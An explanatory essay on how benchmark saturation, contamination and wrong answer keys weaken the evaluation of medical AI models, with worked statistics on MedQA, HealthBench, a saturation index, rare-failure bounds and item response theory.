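# How benchmark saturation weakens the evaluation of AI models in high-stakes domains

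## What benchmarks are and which decisions rest on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI models. Medicine has many: *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) collected 388 candidates from May 2023 to September 2026, 370 of them from 2025 or 2026. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and too close together for their scores to reliably distinguish them. Some of the best-known medical benchmarks are now saturated, so the people who have to judge whether a model is fit for medical work have lost some of the scores they relied on. Meanwhile, developers release new models every few months, and patients and clinicians already ask these models for advice.

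### MedQA

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States licensing exam for doctors. Here is an invented example. A 34-year-old woman has lost weight over two months although she eats well. Her hands tremble, her pulse is 112 beats a minute, her eyes protrude slightly and her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged. What is the most likely cause: (A) antibodies that stimulate the thyroid, (B) too little iodine in her diet, (C) a tumour of the adrenal gland, or (D) a viral infection of the thyroid? To reach the correct answer, A, by reasoning, a model has to recognise Graves' disease from the description alone and then recall what causes it.

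To score a model, a program sends it each question with its answer options, extracts the letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct letters, and guessing among four options earns about 25%. This procedure can go wrong. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists a score of 2.65% for Command R+ on its *MedQA* leaderboard. The model had trouble following the required answer format, and a score so far below guessing can hardly measure its medical knowledge.

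*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of freely available online questions from real and mock board exams for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, with 1,273 for testing and the rest for training and tuning. In a random sample of 100 American questions, 98 described a patient's case and two asked for a single fact.

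In 2020, these questions were very hard for machines. Jin and colleagues built systems that searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages, then had a language model use them to choose an answer. The best system got 36.7% right, barely more than the 36.1% scored by a search program with no neural network. The search was the main problem. Two doctors reviewed the top 25 passages retrieved for each of 100 questions and found no useful evidence for 68 of the questions.

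Later models learned their medical knowledge during training and could answer without looking anything up. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0%, GPT-4o 88.2%, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, 96.5%. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 2020 ones because Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 questions, more than the official test set contains. o1 still had the top score in April 2026, when the ten highest-scoring models were within 0.64 percentage points of each other, or about 13 questions out of 2,000.

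Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models because, it says, almost all recent ones score over 95%. Its table shows slightly more variation, with GPT-5.2 at 94.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.1%, but it is no longer much use for choosing among the leading models.

The high scores may also reflect contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close variants, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The MedQA dataset has been public since 2020, and Vals AI notes that developers may have trained models on it. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers rarely publish their training data.

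### HealthBench

In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench to test models on something closer to real conversations about health, which, unlike exam questions, don't come with the relevant facts already selected or the right answer among the options. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked with the company on 5,000 realistic scenarios in 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation, and a grader marks it against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader records whether the reply met it, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

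Suppose a man writes that his father's speech has suddenly become slurred. Under three criteria, a reply might earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, earn 4 for asking when the slurring began, and lose 8 for advising him to wait until morning. A reply that urges the ambulance but omits the question earns 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese counterpart. Doctors could not apply that many criteria to every new model, so a language model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. OpenAI checked how well its grades agreed with physicians'.

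HealthBench has three further versions. HealthBench Hard is a more difficult selection of conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that two or more physicians validated. The newest, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), has 525 cases based on the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric, and the team deliberately chose cases that were difficult for OpenAI's own models.

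Scores on the original HealthBench rose fast and then flattened. OpenAI put GPT-4o at 32.0, o1 at 41.8 and o3 at 59.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these more recent results:

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

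OpenAI adjusted these figures for length, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion whether or not it is more useful. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every further 500 characters lowers it by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and by 2.99 on the original HealthBench. Without the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 on HealthBench, less than o3 scored in 2025. The two scores come from separate test runs, so they are weak evidence that the newer model gives worse advice, but they show how little the benchmark now measures. The table also covers only one company's models. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*, a page that collects reported scores on that benchmark, lists Meta's Muse Spark first among six models with 42.8, perhaps without a comparable adjustment.

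OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", a level above which flaws and disagreements in the grading outweigh real differences between models, and it recommends HealthBench Professional instead. OpenAI has an interest in which test people use to judge its products, but an independent team reached much the same conclusion about HealthBench. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight models on it, including flagships and much smaller ones, and excluded it because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. HealthBench Professional passed the same check.

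### Who uses the scores

Developers publish such scores when they release a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at the time. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's safety and testing. Its chapter on health opens with the HealthBench results. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI presented the next "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A benchmark can keep up with that pace because running one takes hours or days.

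Hospitals see benchmark scores in sales material. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals, in January 2026, HIT Consultant (2026) published a list of "benchmark breakthroughs" that put the model's lead over competitors on HealthBench Consensus first and a study in the clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan provider, last. Smaller vendors also advertise their scores. Within about a week of the release of HealthBench Professional, Corti was promoting its own system by citing a higher score than OpenAI's in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*.

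A hospital usually buys a product built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies use to build products such as medical devices, but the published score belongs to the model alone. The instructions, search tools and document access that a product adds can change the model's performance considerably. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians' own answers scored 43.7. A buyer who knew only the first score would have underestimated the product by about eleven points, and another product could just as well score lower than its underlying model.

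Buyers who distrust vendors' figures can turn to independent comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines six evaluations, none of them MedQA or HealthBench, into one weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58. The InclusionMed Collaboration also publishes an index, and says that hospitals can use the results to narrow the choice of candidates but still need to validate a particular clinical use in the setting where it will happen.

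Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, review 39 medical benchmarks and argue that standard metrics make regulatory approval easier, since approval processes require consistent and validated measurements. For language models this was still largely a prospect when they wrote. They cite an analysis of 1,016 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, none of which used a large language model as of 2024. They also attribute the popularity of benchmarks to their being cheap and repeatable, and to clinicians and administrators knowing from their own training what it means to pass a licensing exam.

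Much of the research on language models in medical journals also consists of little more than test scores. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 studies evaluating language models in medicine. Only 5% used data from real patient care, and the vast majority relied on exam questions. A hospital that turns to the research literature because it distrusts sales material will therefore find mostly the same kind of evidence.

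### What makes a domain high-stakes

A domain is high-stakes when errors can do serious and sometimes irreversible harm. Medicine is one example, and testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks is another. Widespread use raises the stakes further. Millions of clinicians use ChatGPT every week, and their number doubled within a year, according to *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenMFM's teaching slides on the benchmark.

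The worst errors may also be too rare for a test to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one consultation out of a thousand, a test of 525 randomly drawn cases would contain no such answer about 59% of the time (0.999^525 ≈ 0.59), while a million real consultations would contain about a thousand. Even if testers found no dangerous answers in 525 cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 175 at the usual 95% confidence level. Benchmarks are not random samples, and their makers can deliberately include rare emergencies, but only the ones they have thought of.

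Averages cause a different problem, because good answers on other topics can offset bad answers on safety. The InclusionMed Collaboration broke down the HealthBench Professional results by the type of expertise each case required. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon scored within two points of each other on medical understanding, clinical decision-making and evidence-based medicine, but on safety and ethics DeepSeek scored 21.0 and Gemini scored 51.0. An overall score does not show this gap, which a hospital would want to know about before buying.

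### Four views of what should follow

People who work on medical AI disagree about what to do once a benchmark has saturated. Some want harder tests that are closer to clinical work, so that scores separate the models again. Others hold that no test score can justify deployment, and would require prospective studies, such as randomised trials, which follow a system in real use. A third group largely accepts the high scores as evidence that the models are competent. In their view, slow studies often report on models that developers have already replaced, and so understate what current models can do. A fourth group holds that no evaluation before release can be enough, so review has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

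Some of these views are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about facts. If a model that scores 96% on MedQA does much worse once someone rewords the questions or removes the familiar answer, that undermines the best evidence for reading scores as competence, whereas a stable score would be evidence the sceptics need to explain. Better tests could also narrow the evaluation–deployment gap, the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance in real use, by closing the part that comes from unrealistic questions. They would do less about the part that comes from how people interact with the model, which researchers at Oxford examined by giving chatbots to members of the public.

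A randomised trial usually takes far longer than eleven weeks, so anyone who wants to base deployment decisions on trials has to show that evidence about one version of a model holds for the next. Those who prefer continuous review need to decide what hospitals should measure after release and who has the authority to withdraw a system when the results get worse.

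## How a test stops telling models apart

A question helps to rank two models only if one answers it correctly and the other does not. Suppose twelve models take a test. A question that six of them get right separates 6 × 6 = 36 of the 66 possible pairs, and a question that eleven get right separates 11 pairs. A question that all twelve get right separates no pairs, although it adds to every model's score. As models improve, more questions become easy for all of them, so fewer questions can help rank them.

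Fewer than half of MedQA's test questions separated any of the twelve models in a recent study. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave the models all 1,273 questions in September 2026. Every model answered the same 668 correctly and the same 12 incorrectly, so only the other 593 distinguish between any of them. Many of those 593 mainly separate weak models from strong ones. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed about 414 questions, while the two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, missed 68 each. The top four models scored between 93.95% and 94.66%, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

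Even a new benchmark can have many questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Twelve models all got 143 questions right and all missed another 5, while just 134 questions, a third of the test, accounted for 69% of the separation between pairs of models. Easy questions still confirm that a model knows the basics, but they don't help anyone choose between models.

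### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two conditions in the definition of saturation, that the top scores are too close to tell apart and that they are near the ceiling. Scores are too close when the differences could be noise, which comes mainly from the choice of questions. With a different 1,273 questions of the same kind, every model's score would be slightly different. If the top scores are too close to tell apart but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

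A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if a better kind of model scores well above the rest. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. A saturated benchmark leaves no room for a better model to score well above the others.

Neither condition involves human performance. A benchmark can still work well for comparing models after they pass the human score, as MedQA did. Nananukul and Kejriwal list an expert score of 87% on MedQA. Mistral Large 3 scored 88.8% and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.7%, a gap far too large to be noise.

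Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is sound and covers the ability it is meant to cover, a cluster of top models near the ceiling suggests that they have mastered the task. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether this has happened or whether the test can no longer detect the remaining differences between models.

### The saturation index

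To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions. They first estimate the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its random error:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of questions. In the textbook formula α is 1, so n_eff is just n. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which means taking the square root, so that 1,273 questions count as about 36. They then combine the two standard errors into the standard error of the difference, and divide the gap between the models by it:

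SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

R is the gap measured in units of noise. The saturation index converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

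If the best model on a 1,273-question test scores 96.5% and the fifth best scores 96.0%, they differ by about six questions. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 percentage points, R is 0.11 and the index is about 0.99. With α = 1, the standard error is 0.75 points, R is 0.66 and the index is about 0.64. The top five models in Vals AI's MedQA table score between 96.09% and 96.52% on 2,000 questions, which gives similar index values of 0.99 with α = 0.5 and 0.59 with α = 1.

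So the choice of α moves MedQA from "very high" saturation to "moderate". Under either setting, though, the half-point gap is too small to treat as real by the usual 95% standard, which requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. The choice matters more for other benchmarks. The table below lists five cases from mathematics, programming and general knowledge that Akhtar and colleagues work through, and adds the index that the same formula gives with α = 1.

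| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated with α = 0.5, but under the textbook formula its first- and fifth-ranked models are 2.9 standard errors apart, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

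Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would look unsaturated almost automatically. Another argument for a value below 1 is that some errors, such as those from prompt wording or wrong answer keys, don't shrink as a test grows. But there is no particular reason to choose 0.5 over other values below 1, and it discounts large tests severely, so that a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100.

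Akhtar and colleagues also checked how much their settings affect the results. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but many benchmarks changed bins. Only 48% stayed in the same bin when the team used the top three models instead of the top five, 23% when they set α to 0, and 18% when they set it to 1. They stress that most of the moves were to a neighbouring bin. However, raising α can only lower the index, so the 49 benchmarks (out of 60) that moved when α was set to 1 all came out as less saturated. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks against each other, but an unreliable way to estimate what share of them are saturated.

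The formula has no term for the ceiling, either. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for it, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, a case they describe as stagnation. Anyone who uses the index has to find out separately how high a score could go.

The formula also assumes that each model took a separate test, but the models all answer the same questions and often miss the same ones. In the example above, the best model misses about 45 questions and the fifth best about 51. If the fifth model missed the same 45 and six more, an exact test would put the probability of so lopsided a result by chance at about 3%, which would count as significant. If the two models missed entirely different questions, a gap of six would not be significant. Leaderboards usually publish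 only the totals, so outsiders can't tell how much the errors overlap.

Even a statistically real gap of six questions would hardly matter to a hospital. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a discriminability score that excludes such small gaps by counting two models as different only if they are more than 2 percentage points apart. The ten best models in Vals AI's MedQA results are all well within that margin of each other, so as a group they would score zero.

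*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the saturation index to seven writing benchmarks. The index can't be applied directly to HealthBench, because Akhtar and colleagues designed its error estimate for scores like the percentage of correct answers. They say that tests graded by a language model need their own error estimate.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, including MedQA. They took most of them from 61 reports that the major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts use α = 0.5 and would be lower with α = 1.

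When the team put all the properties into one statistical model, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. Taken alone, this trend is not statistically significant. Older benchmarks may be saturated more often because developers tune their models to familiar tests, because the questions have had more time to get into training data, or because the tests were written to challenge much weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. For anyone hoping to escape saturation with new tests, the 43% figure may matter more than the trend, since it shows that many new tests are already saturated.

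Larger tests had lower indices. A larger test does measure more precisely, but at least some of the association comes from the formula itself, which includes the number of questions. Two benchmarks with identical top scores and different sizes will therefore get different indices.

The study found no sign that secret questions make a test last longer, although many people expect them to. The slides state flatly that private test sets have no protective effect, but the evidence for that is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because it would happen by chance about 7% of the time (0.52⁴ ≈ 0.07) if private benchmarks saturate as often as the rest.

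The comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended tests is more reliable, because it covers 28 benchmarks of one kind and 31 of the other, and the two groups are of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how often the two kinds saturate, but with so few benchmarks they could have missed a gap of up to about 25 percentage points. HealthBench scores flattened quickly, which is consistent with the finding that an open-ended format does not protect a test from saturation.

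Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones. Expert-written tests were somewhat more durable than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and expert authorship is the only design choice for which Akhtar and colleagues report a benefit. They also found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, missing context and overlap with training data.

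### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the medically correct answer loses a point. The best achievable score is then below 100%, and nobody knows by how much until someone checks the key.

In the most thorough check of MedQA, Google researchers had at least three US physicians answer every question in the test set and judge the official answer (*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, 2024). Panels of three unanimously judged that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a lab result, that 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and that 0.7% had more than one correct answer. If these groups don't overlap, that makes about 94 of the 1,273 questions. By majority vote, the panels would have discarded up to 20.9% of the test.

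*Medmarks* (2026) gives an example of such a question, from one practising physician's review of a sample. A 23-year-old woman sees her doctor because she is embarrassed about her nails, and the question then refers the reader to a summary that is missing.

In 2024 these flaws had little effect on the score. Google's model scored 91.1%, and removing the questions that the physicians unanimously faulted raised that only to 91.8%, so most of its mistakes were on sound questions. A model that scores 96.5% misses only about 45 questions, fewer than half the number that the physicians faulted. Even if all 45 misses were on faulty questions, the model would have matched the official answer on about 49 other faulty questions. It may have guessed sensibly or memorised the answers, or the official answers may have been right after all.

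A doctor who knew everything would lose about 3% to wrong answer keys and some more to missing figures. The practical ceiling is therefore 97% or slightly lower, close to where the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard has stayed since o1. Vals AI used a different sample of questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the best models already score about as high as the test allows.

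Only reading the remaining mistakes can show whether they all come from errors in the test, because real failures and errors in the answer key lower the total score in the same way. Errors in the key can also hide failures, since a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key gets credit for it.

Clinicians can't always settle which answer is correct. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports on 319 MedQA questions, chosen mostly because an older GPT-4 model had got them wrong. Two clinicians worked through the questions and saw the model's answers but not the answer key. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. The key may have been wrong, the question may have been hard, or the clinicians, who had trained to UK standards, may have disagreed with American practice.

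The damage can be much worse when a language model helped write the answer key. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as stroke risk. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and a program to calculate the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a newer model recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original, and accepted a result when at least four agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

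Three physicians then worked out 50 of the cases where the two keys differed most themselves. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time. Because of how the cases were chosen, these figures are weak evidence about the test as a whole, but they do favour the new key. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new key than against the old one. Before the audit, a reader of the leaderboard could easily have mistaken those missing points for a lack of ability. Saturation and stagnation are therefore hard to tell apart in practice, because a cluster of models at 70% may mean that the task is still too hard for them or that 30% of the key is wrong.

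Errors like these can also get into models, because developers use benchmark data for training as well as testing. Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original MedCalc-Bench answers and another on the corrected ones. The second scored 13.5 points higher on the cases that physicians had solved.

Whether wrong answer keys change the ranking of models seems to depend on how close the models are. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers removed the invalid questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal, by contrast, found almost no change when they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions from MedQA and three other medical tests, including every question that all twelve models had missed. Removing the 125 questions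 it objected to raised every score by two to three points but changed the order only where one model narrowly overtook another with which it had been tied. Their twelve models ranged from very weak to very strong. Faulty questions matter more among the leaders, where the gaps are under a point. The audit faulted 60 of the 445 questions on which the top four disagreed. No clinician confirmed these judgements, and a language model may well make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it supports.

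Truong and colleagues also offer a less laborious way to find bad questions. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so if the weak models are marked right and the strong ones wrong, the answer key is suspect. They used statistics of this kind to flag questions in nine benchmarks, including MedQA, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. However, the method has a gap where checking a saturated test matters most. When every model gives the same answer to a question, there is no pattern to analyse, so the method would miss a wrong key that all the models have learned to reproduce.

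Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about what models can do is settled. They are particularly worried about governments that write fixed lists of benchmarks into their rules, since those lists are slow to change.

### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose someone has corrected every error in MedQA's answer key, and a model gets all 1,273 questions right. The model could still make mistakes on other questions, and a short calculation shows how many it could make.

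As in the earlier example of 525 test cases, a model that fails on a fraction p of all cases has a chance of (1 − p)^n of passing n independent cases without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

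For MedQA, 3/1,273 is about 0.0024, so a perfect score is compatible with roughly 2,400 errors per million cases. Clinicians already use ChatGPT so much that an error rate too low for any MedQA run to detect reliably might mean thousands of wrong answers within days.

The same arithmetic limits comparisons between models. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 28% chance of a perfect MedQA score, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99% chance. If both get perfect scores, they look identical, although the first fails a hundred times as often. Smaller differences are even harder to detect. To distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 23,500 cases for each model.

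Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A multiple-choice test might conceivably be made that large, but a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, like HealthBench Professional, could not be at any realistic cost. Running the same questions many times shows whether a model is consistent on them, but ten runs of MedQA's 1,273 questions do not provide 12,730 independent cases.

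Wrong answer keys make this worse. If about 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model would appear to fail 30,000 times per million, more than ten times the rate that the calculation above could rule out. Physicians could catch these false failures by reviewing every miss, which is only about 45 questions at 96.5% accuracy. But to find wrong answers that got credit, they would also have to review the other 1,228 questions. Checking a sample of these gives limited assurance. In the audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 60 questions that all twelve models had answered "correctly" and found nothing wrong with any of them. By the 3/n rule, up to 5% of such questions could still have a faulty key, even if the auditor never makes a mistake.

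The bound of 3/n also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. MedQA's are not, since exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected. Patients leave things out, mention irrelevant symptoms and sometimes have two diseases at once. A perfect score would therefore limit the error rate to 2,400 per million only if real cases were just like exam questions.

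## The view that better benchmarks can restore measurement

MedQA has wrong answer keys, easy questions and tidied-up cases, but another test need not share these faults. People who want harder and more realistic tests therefore see saturation as a problem with particular benchmarks, not with benchmarks in general. They can point to HealthBench Professional, which clearly separates GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, while the original HealthBench barely does.

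Benchmarks are also quick to run and easy to repeat. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, point out that measuring clinical usefulness directly usually requires building a model into a health system, which most researchers can't do. Some critics would replace benchmarks with simulated conversations between models and patients, but Alaa and colleagues reply that simulations are also constructed tests and need the same scrutiny.

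### Checking a benchmark against patient records

A benchmark needs construct validity as well as harder questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a test of medical Latin might separate the leading models well and still be useless to a hospital.

Alaa and colleagues borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers have spent decades checking questionnaires such as the Beck Depression Inventory. They check whether a questionnaire's scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses and whether its questions cover the whole condition. A 1982 review found that the Beck inventory fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and omitted agitation. Researchers can run the same checks on a medical benchmark, and hospitals already hold the records needed to do so.

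The team tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis, and the team found ten doctors' notes in which the plan for the patient included it. The models then had to make the corresponding decision for those patients.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records, exam question right | Records, exam question wrong |
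|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. The last column can be calculated from them, because a model's accuracy on all the records is a weighted average of the figures in the two columns on the right. Rounding makes the figures in the last column uncertain by up to about five points.

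MedQA scores did not help in choosing between these models. Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven on the exam but first on the records, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. With only seven models, though, the true correlation could still be strongly positive or strongly negative. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% may understate its ability.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak predictor of success with similar patients, since the third column is only slightly higher than the second. Comparing the third column with the fourth is more favorable to MedQA. PMY MedLlama made the right decision in 45% of cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and in about 9% when it had not. For four of the seven models, the gap is roughly 30 points. So an exam answer is evidence of whether a model can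 apply that piece of knowledge, even though the total score did not show which model was best.

The team also found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment compared with the records. Its cases contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of irrelevant detail. Real notes also have no answer options, and every model's accuracy fell when the team added more options to the MedQA questions.

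Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only the results, so no patient data leaves the hospital. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that the most hospitals had validated.

### The 0.59 correlation

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for the same link in published research. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks, and compared how the models ranked on those tasks with how they ranked on standard benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. MedQA had a correlation of 0.59, the highest of 15 benchmarks. Its correlation with individual tasks was 0.80 for treatment, 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions, and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical texts.

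These findings offer some support for building better benchmarks. MedQA scores best predict performance on the tasks most like MedQA's own questions, so a test built around conversations with patients might predict how well models handle those conversations. The true correlation may also be higher than 0.59, because the comparisons covered only 3.6 models per task on average, and random error in such small comparisons tends to weaken a correlation.

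Sceptics can answer that most of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves tests. Two thirds used multiple-choice questions, and 39% of the results came from board exams or quizzes. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with board exam results but only 0.54 with results from written patient cases. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, had an overall correlation of 0.54, which suggests that much of MedQA's 0.59 reflects a model's general capability rather than its medical knowledge.

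Neither reading helps much in choosing among today's leading models. Kim and Yoon's search ended in January 2025, and the studies they found compared weak models with strong ones, whose MedQA scores can be tens of points apart. The leading models' order on MedQA is mostly noise, so it predicts little.

### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question as equally informative. Exam boards often use item response theory instead, which jointly estimates each candidate's strength and each question's properties. Its common two-parameter version uses three quantities.

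The first is the model's ability, θ. The scale is arbitrary, but researchers usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The second is the question's difficulty, b, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The share of models that miss a question is not a good substitute because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains, it depends on how capable those particular models are. The third is the question's discrimination, a, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. Together they give the probability of a correct answer:

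P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability −0.5 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 0.5 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the answer is weak evidence of either model's ability. A program estimates discrimination (a), difficulty (b) and ability (θ) by finding the values that best fit a table of which models got which questions right.

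Two models with the same percentage score can therefore have different abilities. Suppose a test has four questions, all with difficulty 0. Questions 1 and 2 have a discrimination of 2, and questions 3 and 4 have a discrimination of 0.5. Model A gets only questions 1 and 2 right, and model B gets only questions 3 and 4 right, so both score 50%.

To estimate A's ability, we find the θ that makes its answers most probable. At θ = 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, so the probability of A's four results is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At θ = 0.86, it is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.39 × 0.39, or about 11%, the highest for any θ. The same calculation for B gives θ = −0.86. On a new question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, A would have a 70% chance of success and B a 30% chance. The same method applies to a test of a thousand questions, and four are far too few for a reliable estimate.

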